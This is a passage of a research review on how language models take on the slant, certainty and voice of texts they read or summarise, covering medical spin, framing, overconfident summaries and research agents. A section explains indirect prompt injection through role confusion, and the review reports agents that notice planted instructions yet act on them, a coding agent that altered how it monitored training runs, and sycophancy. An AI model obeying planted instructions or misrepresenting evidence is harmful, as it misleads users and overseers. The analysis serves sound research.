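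The result still isn't purely an effect of style, because loaded terms make claims. "Unprovoked" implies a view of why the war began, and "regime" implies doubt about a government's legitimacy. Someone who supports aid to Ukraine might disagree with a sentence only because it calls the invasion a special military operation. The researchers had planned to hold meaning constant but now describe the test more narrowly, as one of politically loaded wording.

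The differences between topics are at least consistent with this. Terms made the largest difference on Gaza, at 1.10 points, and the smallest on immigration, at 0.28, where the paper's example pair, "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", refers to largely the same people. If terms that add fewer claims have less effect, much of the 0.74 points may come from the claims. Testing that would require rating how much the terms in each pair differ in meaning.

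### Premises and users

Stance differed more, by an average of 1.14 points, when the researchers built a political premise into the prompt. In the multiple-choice version, one statement is that immigrants in the US contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another is that immigration depresses wages. These are compatible, so a model can agree with both without changing its position, but the scoring counts this as a shift. Among the open-weight models, 38.0% of the total difference came from combinations of topic and country in which a model tended to agree with both sides.

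In the written version, the question is how immigration depresses wages, and a helpful answer will probably explain how it might. The average differences reached 2.21 points for Mistral Large. As with the COVID-19 prompts, some of this agreement may come from the model answering the question as posed.

The researchers then put a short description of the user before the unchanged survey questions. They combined age, race, gender, education and political ideology into 2,700 profiles. Changing "conservative" to "liberal" in a profile shifted the answers by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the six open-weight models with enough data, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The other characteristics had much smaller effects.

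Claude's figure is less certain because Claude initially refused 17.9% of these prompts, and refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. The gap was similar, at 0.58 points, when the researchers compared only profiles and questions where Claude answered both users.

These profiles differ by a single word and have no distinctive voice, so a model can shift its stance without any style to copy. They describe the reader of the answer rather than the author of a document, and the model may be trying to please that reader. These shifts therefore don't establish that the model's beliefs changed.

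Geng and colleagues' explanation for the stronger effect of conservative books also doesn't easily fit the POLI-SHIFT results. Liberal profiles moved answers towards what POLI-SHIFT calls the pro-side, yet terms and premises from that side shifted answers about three times as far from those given to the neutral survey questions as terms and premises from the other side did. If models simply had more room to move to the right, the other side's terms and premises should have had the larger effect. The studies use different topics and questions, so neither result settles the matter.

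### Measuring style and stance together

None of these studies measured both how closely an answer matched a text's style and how far the model's stance shifted. Salari and colleagues come closest, but they measured vocabulary and subject matter instead of stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured stance but not whether the written answers repeated the loaded terms.

As a simple first test, researchers could count how often a model that reads "the Kiev regime" uses the word "regime" in its written answers, and check whether those answers oppose aid more strongly than answers that say "the Ukrainian government". Even if they do, repeating the term might not have caused the shift in stance, because the model might repeat it as a result of that shift.

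The reading experiment would allow a better test because each model writes a summary before it answers the survey. Researchers could replace Grok's summary of Kirk's book with one that makes the same points in a flat tone, as in the proposed test with the sollow root leaflet. If Grok still changed about half of its answers, its own imitation of Kirk's voice probably wouldn't be the cause.

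## Do summaries take over the slant of their source?

Summaries often keep the slant of their source, even when they sound nothing like it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given models two accounts of the same trial, one flattering and one plain. But models also add slant to careful texts and remove it from partisan ones, so copying the source's slant can explain only part of what they do.

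### Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look better than the data support. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. The audits found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with clinicians and cancer researchers. Each pair described a cancer trial in which the treatment made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. One version contained spin. The earlier researchers had edited the spin out of the other, keeping it within 25 words of the original length and using labels such as "treatment A" for the drugs. In one pair, the spun version concludes that treatment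 A was "at least as effective" as the comparison drug, while the plain version says it "was not more effective".

The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average but had raised the human experts' ratings by only 0.71. All 22 models shifted more than the experts. The experts also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem with the reporting and allowed for it.

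The shift doesn't show which of a model's two ratings was wrong. The two drugs in the example performed about equally well, so treatment A could still help patients, and a model that rated it low after reading "not more effective" may have been too harsh. The plain version also adds figures on deaths and on how soon the treatment failed, and leaves out a secondary result that looked better for treatment A, so some of the shift must come from the choice of results rather than the voice.

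Yun and colleagues then had all 22 models explain the abstracts in language a fifth grader (about age ten) could understand. Three models rated the treatments again using only these explanations.

| Model giving the ratings | Effect of spin when it read the abstracts | Effect of spin when it read the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 points | 2.47 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 points | 3.59 points |
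| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 points | 4.32 points |

Almost all of the measured effect remained. No people rated the explanations, so it is unclear how much they would mislead a parent or a patient.

The explanations no longer sounded like a medical abstract, but they kept the slant in what they emphasised. One began, "So, this passage is talking about a study". After reading a spun abstract about brain tumours, OpenBioLLM 70B wrote that the treatment didn't improve survival or independence but did lower the risk of the tumours returning. After reading the plain version, it wrote that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes. The abstract's voice may have influenced the models as they read, but they passed on the slant without imitating that voice.

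### Recognising spin and allowing for it

Models could often recognise the spin they passed on. When Yun and colleagues defined spin and asked whether each abstract contained it, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet spin still raised its ratings by 2.5 points.

Some spin is hard to recognise from tone because the paper reports a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open models compare pairs of planned and reported outcomes. By majority vote, three models classified 90% of 2,496 pairs correctly, a modest gain over the score of about 79% they would have got by calling every pair different.

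Yun and colleagues tried three ways to make models account for spin. They also repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using plain versions that GPT-4o wrote.

| Prompt | Effect of spin, 30 cancer pairs | Effect of spin, 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.38 points | 1.99 points |
| States the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract has spin | 2.59 points | 2.00 points |
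| States the correct verdict | 1.94 points | 1.05 points |
| Has the model look for spin and then rate the benefit in the same answer | 1.14 points | Some reduction, but less than with the correct verdict |

The effect may be smaller in the second set because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human editors did. Looking for spin first worked well on the cancer abstracts, and it reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shift to 0.87 points, close to the experts' 0.71.

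All three warnings also told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin, so the lower ratings may partly reflect models following that instruction. One model, AlpaCare 7B, overcorrected and rated treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract had spin than when it didn't. The researchers tested these prompts only on ratings, so the prompts may not keep spin out of a summary. The models are also old, with Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o among the newest.

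### Slant that changes in the summary

Researchers call it framing when a summary favours one reading of the facts, even if every statement in it is true. For *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi studied 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. A jury of three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and a linguist labelled a sample of 320. In that sample, the linguist found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury called framed and 16.3% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the jury's totals. If the jury called 40 out of 100 summaries framed, the corrected rate would be 0.4 × 77.8% + 0.6 × 16.3%, or about 41%.

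By this measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of those on health and science. Larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often exceeded both rates. In one example, a person's summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, "a study says". A model's summary described "a growing scandal" and didn't mention the study.

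The benchmark compares models' summaries with human summaries, not with the articles, so framing in a model's summary, such as scandal, may come from the article itself. But systems fine-tuned on BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Both kinds of system summarised BBC articles, so the articles alone probably don't explain the framing.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 1,000 Amazon reviews, 1,000 broadcast news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. They then counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's. The table totals these changes by direction. The few remaining changes were from positive to negative or the reverse.

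| Model | Reviews: label changed | Became neutral | Stopped being neutral | Interviews: label changed | Became neutral | Stopped being neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 9.9% | 2.4% | 22.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 21.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 15.5% | 9.9% |

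Most of the changes behind Phi-3-mini's 34.5% toned reviews down. Models added slant much more often when summarizing interviews. About one in ten of all the interview summaries turned a neutral source positive or, more often, negative. Some of these changes may be labelling errors, because mislabelling either the source or the summary would count as a change.

A model can also change the tone through what it includes. In 4% to 8% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the text than to the middle. A summary of a review that starts with praise and ends with complaints could therefore be more positive than the review, even if it kept the review's wording.

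Newer systems often reduce the slant of political news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries had less political slant than their source articles, whether the outlet was left-wing, right-wing or centrist. Of 835 articles favourable to Republicans, 41.2% received less favourable summaries. The browsers weakened support for Republicans more often than criticism of them, so the moderation was itself politically slanted.

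In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also found a drift towards centrist framing across nine models, though Grok 4 was the most likely to express a political leaning. The models drifted to the centre both when they wrote summaries and when they rated articles. A single evaluator scored the summaries, and it might have the same tendency, which would exaggerate the measured drift.

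Summaries of several articles can have a slant that the articles as a group lack. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave open models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Centrist views made up only 4% to 22% of the output. Gemma 3 27B's output was 66% right-leaning, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. The input was balanced in every case, so these differences must come from the models.

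### Careful science, confident summaries

Summaries of research are the clearest evidence that copying doesn't fully explain a summary's slant. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions in three ways: applying them to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning findings into recommendations.

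One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Other changes were milder, such as "was frequent" becoming "is common". Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, so some of them may be true.

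Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a conclusion that was broad in one of these ways. When asked simply to summarise them, DeepSeek produced 46 summaries with broad conclusions, ChatGPT-4o produced 65, and Llama 3.3 70B produced 89. Across all the prompts tested, these three models' summaries had broad conclusions more often than the abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points. Summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

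The researchers also compared summaries of full articles with those that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If, for example, 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, this odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is 1.9 times the experts' share.

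These models kept the findings of cautious abstracts but lost much of the caution, so the summaries' added confidence must come from something other than the source's voice. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward answers that sound confident and widely useful. The spin experiment shows that the source still matters, and a model's own tendency to overstate may further exaggerate the claims in a spun abstract.

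The model may also find scientific claims unusually convincing. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, and suggests this is one reason their summaries are sweeping. A more direct test with newer models doesn't support that explanation.

### From "may" to "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and also rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version of each finding sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, although people often disagreed with one another.

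Paraphrasing changed the degree of certainty in 38% to 64% of findings, and news-style rewriting changed it in 44% to 75%. Across these tasks and similar ones with radiology reports, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain. In one radiology example, Qwen3 8B turned a possible sign of lung disease into a definite one.

The researchers also measured whether each model supported or opposed each scientific claim. A model's stance had no meaningful relationship with whether its rewrite made the claim more or less certain. A model can therefore strengthen a claim it was not inclined to believe.

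Register is a better explanation for some of the change. In the news versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find" and changed the certainty less often. The stronger claims here seem to come from the voice the model was asked to write in, rather than the voice of the source. Journalistic habits can't explain everything, because human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty only 23.9% of the time.

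These openings also show that attribution doesn't always protect a reader. "Scientists have discovered that sollow root halves the time it takes to fall asleep" names a source but still presents the claim as true, because "discovered" implies that it is, while "the makers say" leaves open whether the claim is true.

Larger models weren't consistently better. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano, but its changes lowered certainty about twice as often as they raised it.

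In a first test on 500 whole abstracts, the five original models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that Belem and colleagues could match between source and output. They increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five.

The wording of an instruction affects whether it helps. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. In Belem and colleagues' study, when instructions about accuracy also explicitly asked models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. A temperature of zero, which reduces randomness, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the first study, but removing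 randomness led to more changes in certainty in the second.

### Caveats the model never reads

Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, can also misrepresent the evidence they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports and collected evidence for and against each one from the cited documents. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (a fair account of the evidence) to 5. The researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading.

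On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that reached that level was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's flags in a sample. Questions about which of two methods was more promising tended to produce overstated answers, perhaps because they lead the agent to choose one.

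The agents often hadn't read the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. An agent can't copy a source's caution if it never sees the caveats, so Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. For Sonnet 5, the documents alone reduced the share only to 51%, and the instructions alone reduced it to 44%.

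Reading only an abstract can have a similar effect. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B rate how strongly papers stated their main result. In six of the eight journals, it rated the claim stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. He used one model and one publisher, so the pattern may differ for others.

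Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. Models may have removed the hedges, or authors may have become bolder on their own.

### Losing track of who said it

There is less evidence about attribution than about certainty, and much of the recent work concerns AI agents' memories. An agent may condense a long conversation into short notes and consult them later. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how this can turn hearsay or a hedged remark into a confident statement of fact. It helped to instruct the model writing the notes to preserve the speaker's stance, except with one agent that ignored signs of uncertainty anyway.

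Whether a summary keeps a hedge may depend on the hedge's style. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos dropped conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. The summaries lost some of the speaker's doubt along with the casual manner. A summary in a more serious voice could make a tentative remark sound better supported than it was.

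Such losses are hard to detect afterwards. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports that automatic detection found only about half of the hedges and attributions in freely rewritten notes. It proposes a required field for how certain the source was, so that the model can't leave this out. Without a record of the speaker, the agent could repeat a shopkeeper's claim about sollow root as fact in a later conversation.

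## Can a model tell a document's voice from its user's or its own?

A summary can omit who made a claim, but a model may also lose track of the speaker earlier, while reading. Security researchers study this problem because of indirect prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in a document or web page that a model will read for its user. The attack works when the model fails to distinguish these instructions from the user's and follows them, even though developers' rules give such text no authority.

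Role tags are supposed to keep a model from mistaking a document's words for its user's or its own. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify speakers largely by how their text sounds. The style that helps a model guess who wrote a leaflet could therefore also lead it to make this mistake.

### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which use a model's internal activity to estimate who it treats as the speaker of a passage. Ordinary chats would be poor training data for these probes because user messages both have user tags and sound like a user. A probe could learn either signal, and nobody would know which.

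The researchers instead used 250 passages of web text that belonged to no particular speaker. They made five copies of each and tagged one as the system's text, one as the user's, one as a tool's output, one as the assistant's answer and one as the model's reasoning (the notes it writes for itself before answering). The copies had the same words, so only the tags could explain a difference in the model's activity. The researchers also left the tags' tokens out of the probe's training data, so the probe had to learn how a tag affects the words inside it.

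The trained probe gives each role a probability at every token. A probability of 85% for reasoning means that the activity at that token strongly resembles activity inside reasoning tags.

### Style against tags

The researchers first tested the probes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on one conversation about growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags, including the model's reasoning and answers. For each kind of text, the table gives the probes' average probability for its original role.

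| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing or changing the tags made little difference. Even when the reasoning was inside user tags, the probe assigned only a 2% probability to its being the user's. Since the probe had learned only the effects of tags, text that sounds like reasoning must affect the model much as a reasoning tag does.

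The researchers then tested four models on 200 conversations. They kept the messages people had written but had each model write new replies, so that the assistant's text was in the model's own voice. They placed each whole conversation inside tool tags, as if the model had fetched it with a tool.

| Model | User's text, in user tags | User's text, in tool tags | Assistant's text, in assistant tags | Assistant's text, in tool tags |
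|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Under tool tags, text in a user's style still had a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, only 3 to 12 points lower than with the correct tags. The models' own writing had an 85% to 98% probability of being the assistant's. A model that fetches a page it once wrote might therefore process much of it as its own words, although the tests used chat replies, not web pages.

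These were complete conversations, so the order of questions and answers may have helped the models work out who was speaking. When a single request appeared in an otherwise ordinary web page, the average probability that it was the user's was lower, at 51%.

Position also affects which role a model perceives. *The Illusion of Role Separation* had already examined whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or just to memorise known triggers. Ye and colleagues scrambled the turns of 200 conversations, removed the tags and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the prompt's perceived probability of being system text was only about 5%, compared with nearly 100% for untagged text at the beginning.

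Text generally influences a model more when the model perceives it as coming from a trusted speaker. In 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the balance between the two roles' probabilities helped predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. Predictions from this balance scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions from text length scored 0.59.

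Models can mistake who said something even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes Claude giving itself instructions during coding work and then attributing them to Dwyer. Young reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made a similar mistake while monitoring training runs and changed how it monitored them as a result. These are anecdotes, and people dispute whether the model or the software around it caused the errors.

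A sales leaflet, by contrast, sounds like neither a user nor an assistant. It is closer to the web text that Ye and colleagues used to train the probes, such as "Beginners BBQ Class!" The probes could identify the tags around new passages of this kind with high accuracy, so tags do affect how a model represents text when the style doesn't suggest another role. A model that fetches the sollow root leaflet would probably represent most of it as tool output, except perhaps for lines that sound like a request from the user.

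### What the probes leave open

The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish speakers better. The probes are also linear, so they can detect a role only if it corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026) reports that the user and assistant roles were easy to separate this way in every model tested, but that reasoning often wasn't. The tomato conversation used gpt-oss-20b, which separates all the roles unusually well.

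In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer models of similar size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B. They measured how well the probability of the system role distinguished documents with embedded instructions from harmless ones. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the result was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma when the model obeyed the instruction, and 0.63 and 0.76 when it didn't. Perceived role therefore seems related to obedience in these models too, though only weakly in Gemma.

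It is harder to show that the activity a probe reads changes the model's behaviour. Mogford repeated part of the original study on one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction, then tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. One method was too weak to have much effect, and a stronger one had no more effect than random interference of the same size. One of the original researchers replied that the probes measure a consequence of the model's role perception, not its cause. Mogford used only 16 prompts and tested only reasoning-style text, so the result may not apply to text that sounds like a user.

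Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe may distinguish instructions from data without showing what would change the model's next action. But they made agents less likely to obey embedded instructions by editing the models' activity, using directions estimated from cases where agents had obeyed or resisted. The same edits at random positions had little effect. Their probes could still identify roles after the content and format of the text changed, so models may keep more information about a text's source than the tomato conversation suggests.

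### Could a page's enthusiasm spread to the assistant?

Ye and colleagues also suggest that a document could influence a model without giving it any instructions. For example, if a shopping assistant fetches an enthusiastic product page, the page's tone might make the assistant's own persona more enthusiastic and more willing to recommend the product.

The researchers call this idea "speculative and not empirically validated", and their paper doesn't test it. Their essay says there is almost no research on the question and mentions some early testing, without figures. Text about cockroaches on pages selling food didn't make agents buy less, but other traits, such as trust and scepticism, could be shifted.

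If the conjecture is right, the assistant's persona, rather than the inferred author, causes both the voice and the belief. The assistant's judgement could then change before it wrote anything enthusiastic. This would require the page's tone to affect the assistant's persona, and the changed persona to affect its recommendation.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about both in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then used the model's internal activity as it processed those stories to find a pattern for each emotion. These patterns show how the model represents emotions, which doesn't necessarily mean it feels them.

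The researchers found that, in dialogues, Claude represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that it doesn't simply absorb another speaker's mood. In one conversation, the pattern for calm was essentially absent from a user's excited message but appeared in Claude's reply. The pattern for happiness was strong in both, so Claude did share some of the user's excitement. However, the researchers tested users' messages, not retrieved pages.

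They also found that emotion patterns can change a model's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or being trusted with something important, and ranked the activities by Elo score, as chess players are ranked. Adding the pattern for bliss while Claude processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the pattern for hostility lowered it by 303. A 212-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 77% of comparisons. Because the researchers added the patterns to the descriptions and not to Claude's own turn, this is more like changing how attractive an option sounds than changing the assistant's mood.

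Studies of emotional prompts are also inconclusive. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. When users expressed emotion, the models more often sided with people whom they had judged, in a separate evaluation, to be at fault, though this effect was modest in Claude and Llama. Negative emotions tended to have slightly more effect than positive ones. This looks more like sympathy for the user than adoption of the user's mood. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional opening to a prompt usually changed accuracy only slightly.

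To test the conjecture directly, researchers could give an assistant two product pages, one for sollow root and one for an unrelated desk lamp. They would write an enthusiastic and a flat version of the root's page with the same facts, and always keep the lamp's page flat. If the enthusiasm affects the assistant's persona, the assistant should recommend both products more readily after reading the enthusiastic version. If it recommends only the root more readily, it is probably responding to how the page describes the root.

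### Obeying and believing

A model can follow an instruction in a document without accepting any claim as true, because an instruction such as "Reply in French" makes no claim. A model can also believe a claim while keeping track of who made it. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested must have tracked sources, because they favoured tables labelled as coming from a government agency.

Recognising a suspicious instruction doesn't always stop a model from acting on it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls this a knowledge–action gap. Gupta and Tembey report its results for 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an embedded instruction. In 47% of them, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Making models better at telling who is speaking would therefore not be enough to stop them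 from obeying embedded instructions.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closer to separating obedience from belief. The researchers put false facts in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, inside a tag labelled as facts, and gave it questions and tasks that depended on them. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the fact without mentioning where it came from. The researchers counted only these answers as belief. That is a strict rule, since people often cite a source for things they believe.

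The model's internal activity also suggested that it didn't believe the false facts. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote the answers used in this comparison, because the original didn't reliably assert the false facts. Measurements from the prompt alone gave similar results, so the original model seems to have registered the facts as false even though it sometimes used them.

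Some prompts may nevertheless lead a model to believe them as well as follow them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They doubt that Gemini was simply following instructions, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did giving it a much less plausible identity. They suggest that how far a model believes a prompt may depend on how plausible it is. If the same is true of documents, a modest claim that sollow root helps people relax could be more persuasive than an enthusiastic promise that it cures insomnia overnight.

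## Does the model come to believe the text, or does it play a part?

A model that repeats the claims in its context may have changed what it treats as true, or it may be playing a character who holds those views. The answers can look the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for changes in models' internal activity and tested whether writing an essay for one side alters a model's later judgements.

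### Finding a factuality direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates factual from non-factual answers. They mainly used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers began with general yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word. They ran each question twice, once with "Yes" in Gemma's turn and once with "No", and recorded the activity as Gemma processed that word. Supplying both answers let them see how Gemma represented even an answer it would never have given. They then trained a probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones and tested it on the other 10%.

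A probe trained this way was easy to fool. The researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day", when it should give the opposite of every true answer, and added two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe began to score false answers as factual. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer Gemma was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

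To separate factual answers from expected ones, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training set. The expected answer was then sometimes false, so the new probe had to identify factual answers whether or not Gemma was supposed to give them.

They summarised the probe's results in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means the probe now tends to place the false answers on the factual side. A conversation that lowers both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

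### What two conversations did to Gemma

The researchers then put two long conversations in Gemma's context. In one, a user and an assistant discuss whether the assistant is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
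|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity ("Are you a large language model?") | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness ("Do you experience qualia?") | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The margin followed the same pattern. It stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic. This happened in nearly every layer where the probe worked reliably.

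Guessing would score about 50% on these questions, so Gemma's 0% on chakras means it consistently gave the wrong answers. Its 36.4% on consciousness is less clear. If that set had 22 questions, for example, Gemma answered eight correctly, which isn't far enough below half to rule out guessing. People also dispute the correct answers about consciousness, and Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its facts are less ambiguous.

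The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had taken part, but the first came from earlier research with a different model and Gemini wrote the second. The margin changed in a similar way when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost the same. So the effect can occur even when the model didn't produce the words. This is useful for the proposed leaflet experiment, which puts summaries the model didn't write into the model's turn.

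The shift also reversed quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one copy insisted that they were conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, Gemma's factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing. If one side's arguments had persuaded the model, the scores shouldn't have changed with each speaker, since all the arguments stay in the context. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed.

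The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user asks for a story and the assistant provides one. These had much less effect than the other conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin on questions about its subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model reading it, changed the margin somewhat more.

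The assistant's turn contained pages written in a storyteller's voice, yet the model continued to represent the story's claims as false, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that voice causes belief. It may matter more whether the voice implies that the speaker believes the claims. A storyteller doesn't claim that the people in the sun exist, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation speaks sincerely in its own name. But the stories also differed from the conversations in subject, length and number of turns, and nobody tested the same claims in both forms.

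Larger models shifted more. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B model showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

These findings come from very few conversations. They also don't show that the changed activity caused the wrong answers, because the probe recorded Gemma's activity after the answer was in place. In a separate test, just before Gemma answered, the researchers pushed its activity in a direction that normally made it say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no. An internal signal can therefore change meaning during a conversation, which makes any probe of belief harder to interpret.

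### Why another probe found little change

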